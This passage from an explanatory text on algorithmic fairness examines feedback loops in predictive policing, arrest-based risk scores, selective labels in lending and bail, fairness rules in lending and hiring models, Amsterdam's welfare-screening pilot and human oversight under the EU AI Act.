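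The researchers correct the data by discarding a larger share of the crimes that officers discover in places they visit more often. If the officer goes north on 90% of days, the department keeps each crime found there with a probability of 10%, and each crime found in the south with a probability of 90%. On an average day it then adds 0.9 × 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.0090 records for the north and 0.1 × 0.11 × 0.9 = 0.0099 for the south, which is the true ratio of 10 to 11. The department keeps all reported crimes. In simulations, this correction moved both the urn and PredPol towards the correct shares without any change to PredPol's code.

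This correction accounts for how often officers visit a district, but not for what they do there. Suppose the districts have equal crime, but officers in the north stop twice as many people per visit and so find twice as many crimes. Using the corrected data, the model would still send two-thirds of the patrols north. Ensign and her colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if recorded crime does not follow true crime, and they cite considerable evidence that the two differ.

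### Oakland and Los Angeles

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared Oakland's police records with an estimate of drug use made without police data. They combined a simulated population matching the city's demographics with a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people in each neighbourhood used illegal drugs. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city and roughly equal across races, but two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

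They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. This is the study's most widely quoted result, but it involves no feedback. The algorithm reproduced a pattern already in the records, which is a form of label bias.

In a separate simulation of the loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they added those crimes to its data. The algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already targeted. The simulation didn't test whether patrols actually uncover that much extra crime.

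Critics pointed out that people do not always use drugs at home and that PredPol's makers do not use it to predict drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human-rights research group HRDAG, Lum and Isaac reply that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing. This only partly answers the first objection, since street dealing could explain some of the concentration in the other 35% of incidents. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because a health survey offers an independent check, which burglary lacks. That is a fair reason, but it leaves open how far the result applies to burglary.

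*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used arrest data from a field trial of the same algorithm in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 squares to patrol. The map came from either the algorithm or a human crime analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which. The trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

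The mix of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ detectably between the algorithm's days and the analysts' days, across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the squares (p = 0.40). Total arrests did not rise on the algorithm's days. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the squares on those days, but more crime also happened there. Arrests per reported crime were similar on both kinds of day in two divisions. In the third, the rate was lower on the algorithm's days, at 8.5% compared with 14.9% on the analysts' days. Brantingham and colleagues disclose in the published version that two of the three researchers were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

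This does not refute the Oakland study, because the Los Angeles trial compared the algorithm with analysts, while Lum and Isaac compared it with an estimate of actual offending. If analysts and algorithm both sent officers to neighbourhoods that police already watched too closely, the trial would show no difference. Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the arrests were biased. They also expect less favourable results if a department gives the software data on arrests or on offences that officers have discretion to pursue, and drug possession is such an offence.

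The trial also could not have detected a feedback loop. A loop builds up over months through the crime records, and policing on both the algorithm's days and the analysts' days drew on and added to the same divisions' records, so any accumulated distortion would have affected both. To detect a loop, researchers would have to randomize whole districts instead of days and keep each district's data separate for a year or more.

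### What patrols do to the records

The urn model assumes that more patrols lead to more recorded crime. But patrols also deter crime, which has the opposite effect. If officers keep burglars away from a square, fewer burglaries enter the data, the square's predicted rate falls, and the patrols move elsewhere.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) found signs of both effects in an American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. On 20 November 2019, the police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used to make predictions, which changed the squares marked for patrol on officers' maps. In the background, the software kept calculating which squares the old settings would have selected, so Jabri could compare the squares officers were told to patrol with those that the old settings selected but officers were no longer shown.

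| Recorded per 1,000 squares per shift | Average in PredPol squares | Estimated effect of sending the square to officers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crimes | 9.3 | −2.9 |
| Calls about gunshots | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.8 |

Serious crime fell by about 30%, and crime did not appear to move to neighbouring squares. The estimate for gunshots is imprecise, and the estimate for traffic incidents is only marginally significant. Gunshot calls were one of the software's inputs, so they could have drawn patrols back to the same squares, while the fall in serious crime would have sent patrols elsewhere. Traffic incidents were not an input. If they had been, the feedback loop would have included offences that officers often find by choosing whom to stop.

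The effects on arrests also differed by race. In and around the targeted squares, arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people but not among Black people. Jabri also found weaker evidence that arrests of Black people in traffic incidents rose. The Los Angeles trial might have missed such a pattern because it compared two maps, while Jabri compared squares on the map with similar squares off it.

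Jabri's study shows that a deployed system's instructions can change what police record, which is one step in the feedback loop. It does not track later predictions to see whether the altered records made patrols more concentrated. The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) examines more than 5.9 million real PredPol predictions and finds persistent racial and income differences between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not. A feedback loop could have caused this disparity, but so could differences in crime or in how often residents call the police.

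The case for runaway loops in policing therefore rests mainly on mathematics and simulation. Ensign's urn model and Lum and Isaac's simulation with an extra 20% both show that a loop can form under stated assumptions. None of these field studies tracked a deployed model through successive rounds of new data to measure whether its errors grew. Some opportunities for such a study have passed. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Oakland's city council voted to ban predictive policing in 2021.

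### How unequal enforcement enters a risk score

Differences in enforcement reach the courts through arrest records, whether or not a feedback loop amplifies them. Most criminal risk tools use past arrests or convictions as inputs, and developers judge the tools by how well they predict new arrests, so the same distortion can affect both the predictions and the test of their accuracy.

Suppose police make an arrest for 20% of offences by members of group A and 10% of offences by members of group B. Someone from A with two arrests has committed about 10 offences, and someone from B with two arrests has committed about 20. A tool that counts arrests gives both the same score, so a researcher who compares people with equal arrest records will conclude that it treats the groups alike. But among people who have committed 20 offences, those from A have about four arrests and those from B about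 two, so the tool gives A's members higher scores.

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues tried to measure this effect in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023). They took court records for 10,000 people in Harris County, Texas, and calculated their scores on four tools in current use. They then estimated how many offences had not led to an arrest by dividing the arrests in each group by its arrest rate, which they took from two national surveys. One survey asks people about their own drug use and drunk driving, and the other asks victims about crimes against them. The researchers assigned the missing offences at random within each group, giving more to people with more arrests. The table shows how much higher Black people scored than white people of the same sex and similar age, as a percentage of each tool's range.

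| Tool | Matched on arrests | Matched on arrests plus simulated offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| OGRS3, a British reconviction scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia's pretrial tool | 2.8 | 10.7 |

A check based on arrests would have found almost nothing on three of the four tools. The score for violent arrests probably changed less than the score for any arrest because it excludes drug offences and drunk driving, for which arrest rates differ strongly by race. Hispanic people showed no similar increase, but the victim survey had too little data on them, and the researchers had to use white people's arrest rates for many offences.

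The second column depends heavily on simulation. The simulation applies national arrest rates to one Texas county, and nobody knows which individuals committed the missing offences. Zilka and colleagues varied their assumptions about how to distribute these offences, and the gap between Black and white people remained, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size. The column also compares people with similar past offending, who may still differ in how likely they are to reoffend.

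### The outcomes a lender never sees

Arrest records contain too much about some people, while loan records leave out the outcomes for others, because a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. This is the same selective labels problem that arises with jailed defendants. A model trained on such records can look neutral only because the cases that would reveal its errors are missing.

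Suppose 100 applicants from each of two groups have the same credit score. Loan officers accepted 80 from group A and 50 from group B, based partly on impressions they did not write down. The table shows two possible versions of group B.

| | Group A | Group B, if officers refused people arbitrarily | Group B, if officers spotted bad risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 80, of whom 8 default | 50, of whom 5 default | 50, of whom 5 default |
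| Refused | 20, of whom 4 would have defaulted | 50, of whom 5 would have defaulted | 50, of whom 25 would have defaulted |
| Default rate in the lender's records | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Default rate among all applicants | 12% | 10% | 30% |

A model trained on the accepted applicants predicts a 10% risk for everyone with this score, and an auditor with the same records will find it calibrated within each group. Yet those records are consistent with group B's true risk being slightly lower than group A's or more than twice as high. Blattner and Nelson address this by looking at applicants' other debts, which works only for applicants who have them.

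Selective labels also produce a feedback loop. A lender that wrongly believes a group is safe will lend to its members, lose money and discover the mistake, but a lender that wrongly believes a group is risky will refuse them and collect no evidence that it was wrong. Each new version of the model then learns from records in which that group hardly appears. This differs from over-policing, which generates records that seem to confirm the original prediction.

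### Using judges to estimate the missing outcomes

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) uses 595,186 New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013 to estimate what would have happened if judges had released the people they detained. The method relies on the city's rotation of judges between shifts, which means that strict and lenient judges in the same court see similar defendants.

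If a judge released everyone, no outcomes would be missing, and the misconduct rate among her defendants would be the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, but her rate can be estimated from those of other judges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct rates of 27%, 30% and 33% among those they release. The misconduct rate rises three points for every ten-point increase in the release rate, so a judge who released everyone would see a rate of about 36%. The researchers fitted such trends to 268 judges, separately for white and Black defendants. This method does not assume that a lenient judge releases everyone a stricter judge would, unlike the simpler two-judge comparison used earlier to explain overrides.

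They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would miss court or be rearrested if released. They then built a machine-learning model that didn't use race, trained it on the released defendants, and had it recommend release for 73% of all defendants, the city's actual release rate. They extended the same trends to the model's recommendations to estimate how many of the people it would have released would miss court or be rearrested. The table shows release recommendations calculated from these estimates.

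| Share the model would release | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Those who would commit misconduct | 65% | 49% |
| Those who would not | 85% | 83% |

On average across both kinds of defendant, the model recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This difference accounted for about three-quarters of the total racial gap in its recommendations. A simpler model based on a widely used pretrial tool had a similar gap of 6.7 points.

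The gap that Arnold and colleagues call discrimination is a difference in error rates, which one would expect even from a calibrated score when base rates are 35% and 44%. Most of the gap arises among defendants who would go on to commit misconduct, because the model recommends release more often for the white defendants in that group. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the racial difference was small and not statistically significant at the city's release rate. Someone mainly worried about jailing harmless people would therefore find the result less alarming than the 8-point gap suggests.

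The correction for missing outcomes also made little difference to the measured gap, which would have been only 1.2 points smaller using released defendants alone. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull retrained a simpler model to account for the detained defendants in a later version of the work, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024). The model's average squared error fell by about 12.5%, but the racial gap in its scores hardly changed. Selective labels therefore reduced the model's accuracy more than they hid its unfairness. That may not hold elsewhere, because New York releases nearly three-quarters of its defendants, and a lender that refuses most applicants knows much less about the people it turns away.

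The estimates depend on extending a trend beyond the data, since even the most lenient judges detain some people. Different ways of extending it gave gaps of 7.9 to 8.6 points, so the choice mattered little here. The definition of misconduct matters more because it includes rearrest, so the records estimated for detained defendants would reflect any bias in whom the police arrest.

Arnold and colleagues suggest using the same approach for lending, medical diagnosis and foster care. It needs decision-makers who receive similar cases but differ in strictness. A bank whose loan officers use their own judgement may have this variation, but a bank that applies a single automatic cut-off does not, so it would have to accept some applicants below the cut-off to learn whether its model is wrong about them.

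## When decisions change people's prospects and choices

Some feedback loops would remain even if records were perfect. A borrower who cannot repay a loan ends up poorer, so the decision to lend has changed the finances of the person the lender will assess next year. Decisions also affect people's choices, such as whether to train for a job they do not expect to get. In both cases, gaps between groups can grow or persist even while a model describes each group correctly.

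### Loans that lower a group's credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled one round of lending. In their simulation, borrowers who repay gain 75 points on their credit score and those who default lose 150. If a borrower repays with probability q, the expected change is

75q − 150(1 − q) = 225q − 150

The expected change in a borrower's score is positive when q, the probability of repayment, is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank profits only when q is above 80%. A bank that cares only about profit therefore turns away some people who would probably benefit from a loan, but it never lends to anyone whose score it expects to fall.

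A fairness rule can make the bank lend to such people. Suppose 100 people from a disadvantaged group apply. Thirty of them have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance and 50 have a 20% chance. In another group, ten times as large, 70% of applicants have a 90% chance and the rest have a 50% chance. Without the rule, the bank approves 30% of the first group and 70% of the second.

One common rule requires equal approval rates. Another requires equal true positive rates, which here means that among people who would repay, the same share in each group gets a loan. Because the other group is so large, the cheapest way for the bank to meet either rule is to make more loans to the disadvantaged group.

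| What the bank does | Loans to the disadvantaged group | Share of its would-be repayers who get one | Expected defaults | Average score change across the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes profit | 30 | 52% | 3 | +15.8 |
| Equalizes true positive rates | 50 | 81% | 8 | +19.5 |
| Equalizes approval rates | 70 | 88% | 24 | −1.5 |

Under both rules the bank lends to the 20 people with a 75% chance, who gain 19 points each on average. To equalize approval rates, it must also lend to 20 people with a 20% chance, who lose 105 points each on average. If the bank approved only half of the other group, equal approval would mean 50 loans, and the disadvantaged group's average would rise by 19.5 points.

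Equalizing approval rates is sometimes safer for a group than equalizing true positive rates. If the weakest 50 applicants had a 50% chance of repaying, the bank would need 74 loans to equalize true positive rates and only 70 to equalize approval rates. The group's average score would rise by about 10 points with 74 loans and 12 with 70, compared with 15.8 if the bank considered only profit. Equalizing true positive rates can even reduce lending to a disadvantaged group if the bank already accepts nearly all of the group's members who would repay. Liu and colleagues prove that either rule can raise or lower the group's average score, and that neither is better in every case.

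They also ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, requiring equal approval rates lowered Black borrowers' average score, while requiring equal true positive rates had about the same effect as maximizing profit. When a default cost ten times as much, neither rule lowered the average.

This exercise used real scores and repayment rates, but the loans and the score changes of 75 and 150 points were hypothetical. The model also assumes that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged. If refusals do harm, generous lending looks better than it does in the model. Generous lending also looks better if the bank underestimates how often the disadvantaged group repays, because the bank then starts by lending too little.

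Results can change again when applicants come back for a second loan. Suppose a bank breaks even today on an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying. If repaying raises that chance to 88%, the next loan earns an average of 0.4 times the profit on a repaid loan. If the borrower defaults, the bank refuses the next application and loses nothing more. The first loan therefore adds an expected future profit of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 times the profit on a repaid loan, while a refusal adds none.

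Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, generalize this reasoning. They prove that, under certain conditions, a lender that gives fairness little or no weight eventually does worse than a fairer lender on profit, fairness or both, and better on neither. But borrowers do not necessarily gain when the lender does. If a lender judges itself by how many people it classifies correctly, a default can improve its results, because someone whose score has collapsed is easy to classify.

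Over many rounds of decisions, the outcome depends on what researchers assume about borrowers. In the lending simulator of *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), objectives based on equal true positive rates left a fifth to a quarter of each group without any loan, and the disadvantaged group's access declined over time. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) uses a different stylized model and finds that long-run gaps can vanish with little loss if the decision-maker follows a simple policy of investing in people.

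### Low expectations that come true

In the lending model, the groups differ from the start. Coate and Loury (1993) showed in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* that a lasting gap can also arise between groups that begin identical. In their model, workers first decide whether to pay for training, which costs some people more than others. Employers then see each worker's group and the result of an imperfect test, and decide whom to promote to a demanding job that only trained workers do well.

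A version of their example shows how this works. Trained workers pass the test 40% of the time, untrained workers fail it 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. An employer gains 1 by promoting a trained worker and loses 3 by promoting an untrained one, so the employer gains on average when the chance that the worker is trained is above 75%. Promotion is worth 1 to a worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

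Suppose employers believe that 80% of group A and 40% of group B are trained. Among workers with unclear results, they would then expect 92% of those from A and 67% of those from B to be trained. Employers promote the A workers and reject the B workers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' belief about the share trained | 80% | 40% |
| Decision when the result is unclear | Promote | Do not promote |
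| Chance of promotion with training | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of promotion without training | 20% | 0% |
| Gain in that chance from training | 80 points | 40 points |
| Share who find training worth its cost | 80% | 40% |
| Share promoted | 84% | 16% |

The last step confirms the belief that started the process. Both columns are *equilibria*, meaning that nobody has a reason to change their behaviour. Either group could have ended up in either column. Employers and workers would both be better off if group B were in the same position as group A.

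A model trained on these employers' records, with group membership as an input, would be calibrated within groups, and the employer could apply the same 75% threshold to everyone. The model would pass both tests of neutrality, but using it would maintain the gap.

Small errors in employers' beliefs correct themselves. If employers come to think that 45% of group B are trained, they still refuse to promote workers with unclear results, and the trained share stays at 40%. But if the belief rises above 50%, employers start promoting these workers, training pays better, and the share climbs to 80%. Workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet, so no single employer can cause this change, and employers have to change together or a government has to intervene.

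The simplest intervention is to require the same decision for the same test result in both groups. Workers in both groups then have the same reason to train. If B makes up a tenth of the workforce, 76% of all workers are trained at first, so employers promote everyone with an unclear result, and the trained share of B rises to 80%. If B made up more than three-quarters of the workforce, the trained share of all workers would start below 50%, and the trained share of A would fall to 40%. Coate and Loury set this remedy aside because a regulator can rarely see everything an employer relied on. Compliance would be easier to check if employers had to base their decisions on a recorded score.

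They concentrate instead on a rule that employers promote equal shares of both groups. This rule can backfire. To promote 84% of B when only 40% are trained, employers must promote everyone who passes or gets an unclear result, plus two-thirds of those who fail. An untrained worker from B now has a 73% chance of promotion, so training raises that chance by only 27 points and fewer people train. Employers then have to lower their standard again, and the trained share eventually settles at 20%, half its level before the rule.

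In this example that happens if B makes up less than about 19% of the workforce, because promoting unqualified members of a small group costs employers less than holding back qualified members of a large one. In other circumstances an equal-promotion rule is certain to end the stereotype. As a rough guide, Coate and Loury say it will do so if the test is a poor measure of who is trained, or if training would not be worthwhile for the average worker even when it raises the chance of promotion as much as it can.

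### Why a stable model need not be a good one

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions performative when they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Because each model changes the population in its own way, a developer has to judge a model's future accuracy on the population that results from its use.

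Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it best fits the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on that data gives the same model back. They call a model *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error of all models when each is judged on the data that its own use produces. An adaptation of their biased-coin example shows that the stable and optimal models can differ.

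Suppose 62% of borrowers in the east of a city and 38% in the west would default if the bank treated everyone alike. The bank predicts each area's default rate and adjusts its interest rates accordingly. The actual default rate then rises one point for every four points the prediction is above 50%, and falls one point for every four points it is below.

| | Predicted default rate, east and west | Resulting default rate, east and west | Average squared error |
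|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 66% and 34% | 66% and 34% | 0.224 |
| Optimal model | 74% and 26% | 68% and 32% | 0.221 |

The stable model's predictions are exactly right for both areas, but using it has widened the gap between the areas from 24 to 32 points. The optimal model widens the gap further, to 36 points, because exaggerating the difference pushes outcomes further from 50%, where they are easier to predict. Neither stability nor low error is evidence that a model treats the areas equally or leaves borrowers better off.

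Another problem is that several predictions can be stable at once. For Coate and Loury's employers, the belief that 40% of group B are trained is stable, and so is the belief that 80% are. Retraining a model on new data will not move it from the first to the second. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model close to the optimal one if people respond only mildly to changes in the model and the measure of error has certain mathematical properties. Without such conditions, methods that search for a stable model can arrive at the one with the highest error, according to *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021).

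### When adapting costs some people more

People who know how a model works may change what it measures about them. Applicants to an American university can pay for coaching that raises their score on the SAT, an admissions test, without making them better prepared for a degree. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) studied what happens when such changes are harder for one group than another and the institution must apply the same rule to both.

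In a hypothetical example, a college wants to admit everyone who would score at least 60 without coaching. Coaching costs applicants from group B twice as much per point as applicants from group A, so those from A can afford to add up to 20 points to their scores and those from B up to 10. The college knows this and raises its cut-off.

| Cut-off | Lowest uncoached score that gets in, group A | Lowest uncoached score that gets in, group B |
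|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 60 |
| 75 | 55 | 65 |
| 80 | 60 | 70 |

With a cut-off of 75, the college admits unqualified applicants from A who would have scored between 55 and 60 without coaching, and rejects qualified applicants from B who would have scored between 60 and 65. Moving the cut-off to avoid one of these errors produces more of the other. Hu and colleagues prove that even when the college knows each group's costs exactly, its best rule still makes errors that favour the group with lower costs. Paying for some of B's coaching can reduce the errors, but Hu and colleagues also find cases in which the college then sets a rule so demanding that both groups end up worse off.

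Qualified people who get in also pay to do so. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the *social burden* of a rule as the average cost that qualified people would have to bear to be accepted. Consider an applicant who would score 65 without coaching, and suppose a place is worth the most that anyone in either group would spend on coaching. With a cut-off of 70, the five extra points cost a quarter of the place's value in group A and half in group B. With a cut-off of 75, the ten extra points cost half of its value in group A and all of it in group B, so the gap between the groups doubles. Milli and colleagues prove that any gain in accuracy over the rule that ignores strategic behaviour raises the social burden, and that the disadvantaged group can bear more of it.

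Equal acceptance rates do not necessarily solve this. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) points out that the burden on a group depends on how far its rejected members are from the threshold, which an acceptance rate does not measure.

These models treat coaching as pure waste, whereas training in Coate and Loury's model makes people better at the job. Much of what applicants do is somewhere in between. If coaching also teaches useful mathematics, a college that raises its cut-off to offset coaching penalizes some applicants who learned less because they could not afford coaching.

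### What happens to people afterwards

All of these loops depend on a decision having lasting effects on the person, and researchers have measured some of those effects directly. The best evidence on detention comes from courts that assign bail judges more or less by chance. In *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (2018), Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang compared similar defendants who were assigned different judges in Philadelphia and Miami. Among defendants whose release depended on which judge they got, release raised the chance of having a formal job three to four years later by about nine percentage points, a relative increase of roughly a quarter. As in Harris County, detention also made conviction more likely.

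A conviction can then count against the person in later risk scores, as a felony conviction did in Kentucky. Two defendants who posed the same risk can therefore get different scores at their next arrest because only one could pay bail at the first. The higher score may even be accurate if the detained defendant lost a job as a result and this raised their risk. But Dobbie and his co-authors found that detention had no net effect on crime, because it prevented some offences before trial and led to others afterwards. The evidence that detention does lasting harm to employment is therefore stronger than the evidence that it creates the risk a model later detects.

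*Expanding Credit Access* (2010), a field experiment by Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, is the closest test of the lending model. A South African lender encouraged its staff to approve a random selection of applicants it had narrowly rejected. Within about a year, the selected applicants were more likely to have a job and less likely to have gone hungry than the comparison group, and the loans appeared to be profitable. These applicants resemble the people in the lending example with a 75% chance of repaying, whom a cautious bank refuses although a loan would help them. The experiment provides little evidence about people far below the cut-off, whose losses lower the group's average in Liu and colleagues' model.

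Studies of bad credit records disagree about their effect on work. Marieke Bos, Emily Breza and Andres Liberman found in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (2018) that keeping a past default on a Swedish person's record for one more year reduced employment by three percentage points. In *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (2020), Dobbie and another group of co-authors studied Americans whose credit reports stopped showing an old bankruptcy. Their credit scores and borrowing rose, but employment and earnings did not change. The Swedish study looked at people on the margins of the job market, for whom an employer's doubts may matter more. A fall in credit score is not the same as a fall in welfare, although the lending models use it as a reasonable proxy.

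In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (2017), Dylan Glover, Amanda Pallais and William Pariente tested whether expecting workers to perform poorly can make them do so. They studied cashiers in a French supermarket chain who worked under different managers on a nearly random schedule. On days with a manager who had scored as biased on a psychological test, minority cashiers were absent more often and scanned items more slowly, while other cashiers' work did not change. Biased managers seemed to pay less attention to minority cashiers, who then made less effort. Coate and Loury describe a different mechanism, in which workers decide against training years earlier, but the study does show that an employer's attitude can change the performance that would later appear to justify it.

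None of these studies followed a predictive model through several rounds of decisions. According to the survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024), researchers in this field usually propose a model of how people respond, show that a biased policy leads to unfairness within it, and suggest a fairer policy. Perdomo and colleagues, for example, tested their theory on a population drawn from real data, but they modelled how that population would respond to predictions. There is good evidence for individual links in the loops, especially the effect of detention on work and the benefit of a loan to someone just below a lender's cut-off. But predictions of whether those links combine to push groups steadily apart, and how fast, come from models whose results change with their assumptions.

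## Adjusting the model, human oversight and testing in use

Agencies that find a disparity often start by adjusting the model, because they can do this without changing how officials work and can check the result immediately on past cases. Changing the label in the hospital software, for example, removed most of the gap in illness between Black and white patients with equal scores. Equalizing error rates usually means treating people with the same risk differently. Tests on past cases only show what the adjusted model would have flagged, while what happens to people also depends on who applies next and on the officials who handle their cases. Amsterdam tested one adjustment on past welfare applications and then on live ones, and got opposite results.

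### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city built a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's decision. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics of applicants, such as their assets and any earlier benefits. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postal codes.

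To test fairness, the city also measured the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, and wanted that share to be equal across groups. This differs from the false positive rate, which is the share wrongly flagged among only the people whose applications did not need investigating. The table shows figures for the original model, taken from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

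| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's test) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the city's test, because it was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag them than Dutch applicants. It was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. However, the last row shows that a flag was more reliable for non-Dutch applicants. The figures imply that city staff judged 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data to need investigating. Because these base rates differ so much, no imperfect model could have passed every test.

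The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose investigators had found problems with 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones. A standard method counts each of the 60 as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25 cases, so that both sets add up to 50. It does the reverse for Western applicants. The two groups then have equal base rates in the weighted data, so a characteristic that only indicates nationality doesn't help the model predict problems.

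On past applications, reweighting nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. The city did not try to correct other gaps. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and so did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often a flag was wrong.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than the city had intended and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

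Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients, so the model greatly overestimated how often cases needed investigating. That would explain the extra flags, which the city could have fixed by raising the threshold, but not why the bias changed direction.

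The correction may have suited the old applications but not the new ones. Suppose the original model wrongly flagged 20% of non-Western and 10% of Western applicants in the old data, and reweighting halved the non-Western rate to 10%. If the original model would have wrongly flagged 12% of each group among the new applicants, the same correction would leave 6% of non-Western and 12% of Western applicants wrongly flagged. But the gap between men and women also reversed, although the city had not reweighted by sex, so overcorrection cannot be the whole explanation.

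Staff judgement may also have contributed. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, an employee checked each flag before a full investigation began. A flag counted as wrong if staff saw nothing to investigate, so any bias in their judgement would look like bias in the model. Chance is also hard to rule out. If half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 19.5% of them and 16% of men (a relative difference of 22%, as reported), the gap of 3.5 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 3.7 points.

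The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not be sure the model wasn't discriminating. Caseworkers went back to screening applications themselves. Before the pilot, the city had measured their errors and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants, the same groups that the reweighted model later disadvantaged. Stopping the pilot protected people from a model that didn't work well, but there is no evidence that it made wrongful investigations more equal.

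### What the law expects of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act relies partly on human overseers to notice if an adjusted model still fails in use. High-risk AI systems must be designed so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's summary on its *Article 14* page. The Commission's *AI Act* page gives software that marks exams, sorts CVs or scores credit applicants as examples of the many systems the law counts as high-risk.

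Article 14, which activeMind.legal reproduces, requires the system's design to let overseers understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system. Article 14 does not set a standard for how many errors overseers must catch, or for how equal the resulting decisions must be.

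The article does not apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the purposes listed in the law's third annex, which cover exams, hiring and credit. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

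### Teachers who reviewed an unfair mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether professionals correct an obvious mistake. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the pupil deserved 8 and the proposed mark was too harsh. The others saw only one, so the pupil deserved 2 and the mark was too lenient. Teachers were also told, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

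The researchers use "fairness gap" to mean the distance between the teacher's mark and the correct one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of three points in either scenario. The term does not refer to a gap between social groups, and the experiment did not compare groups of pupils.

| | Average error, colleague's mark | Average error, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
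|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed mark too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Proposed mark too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

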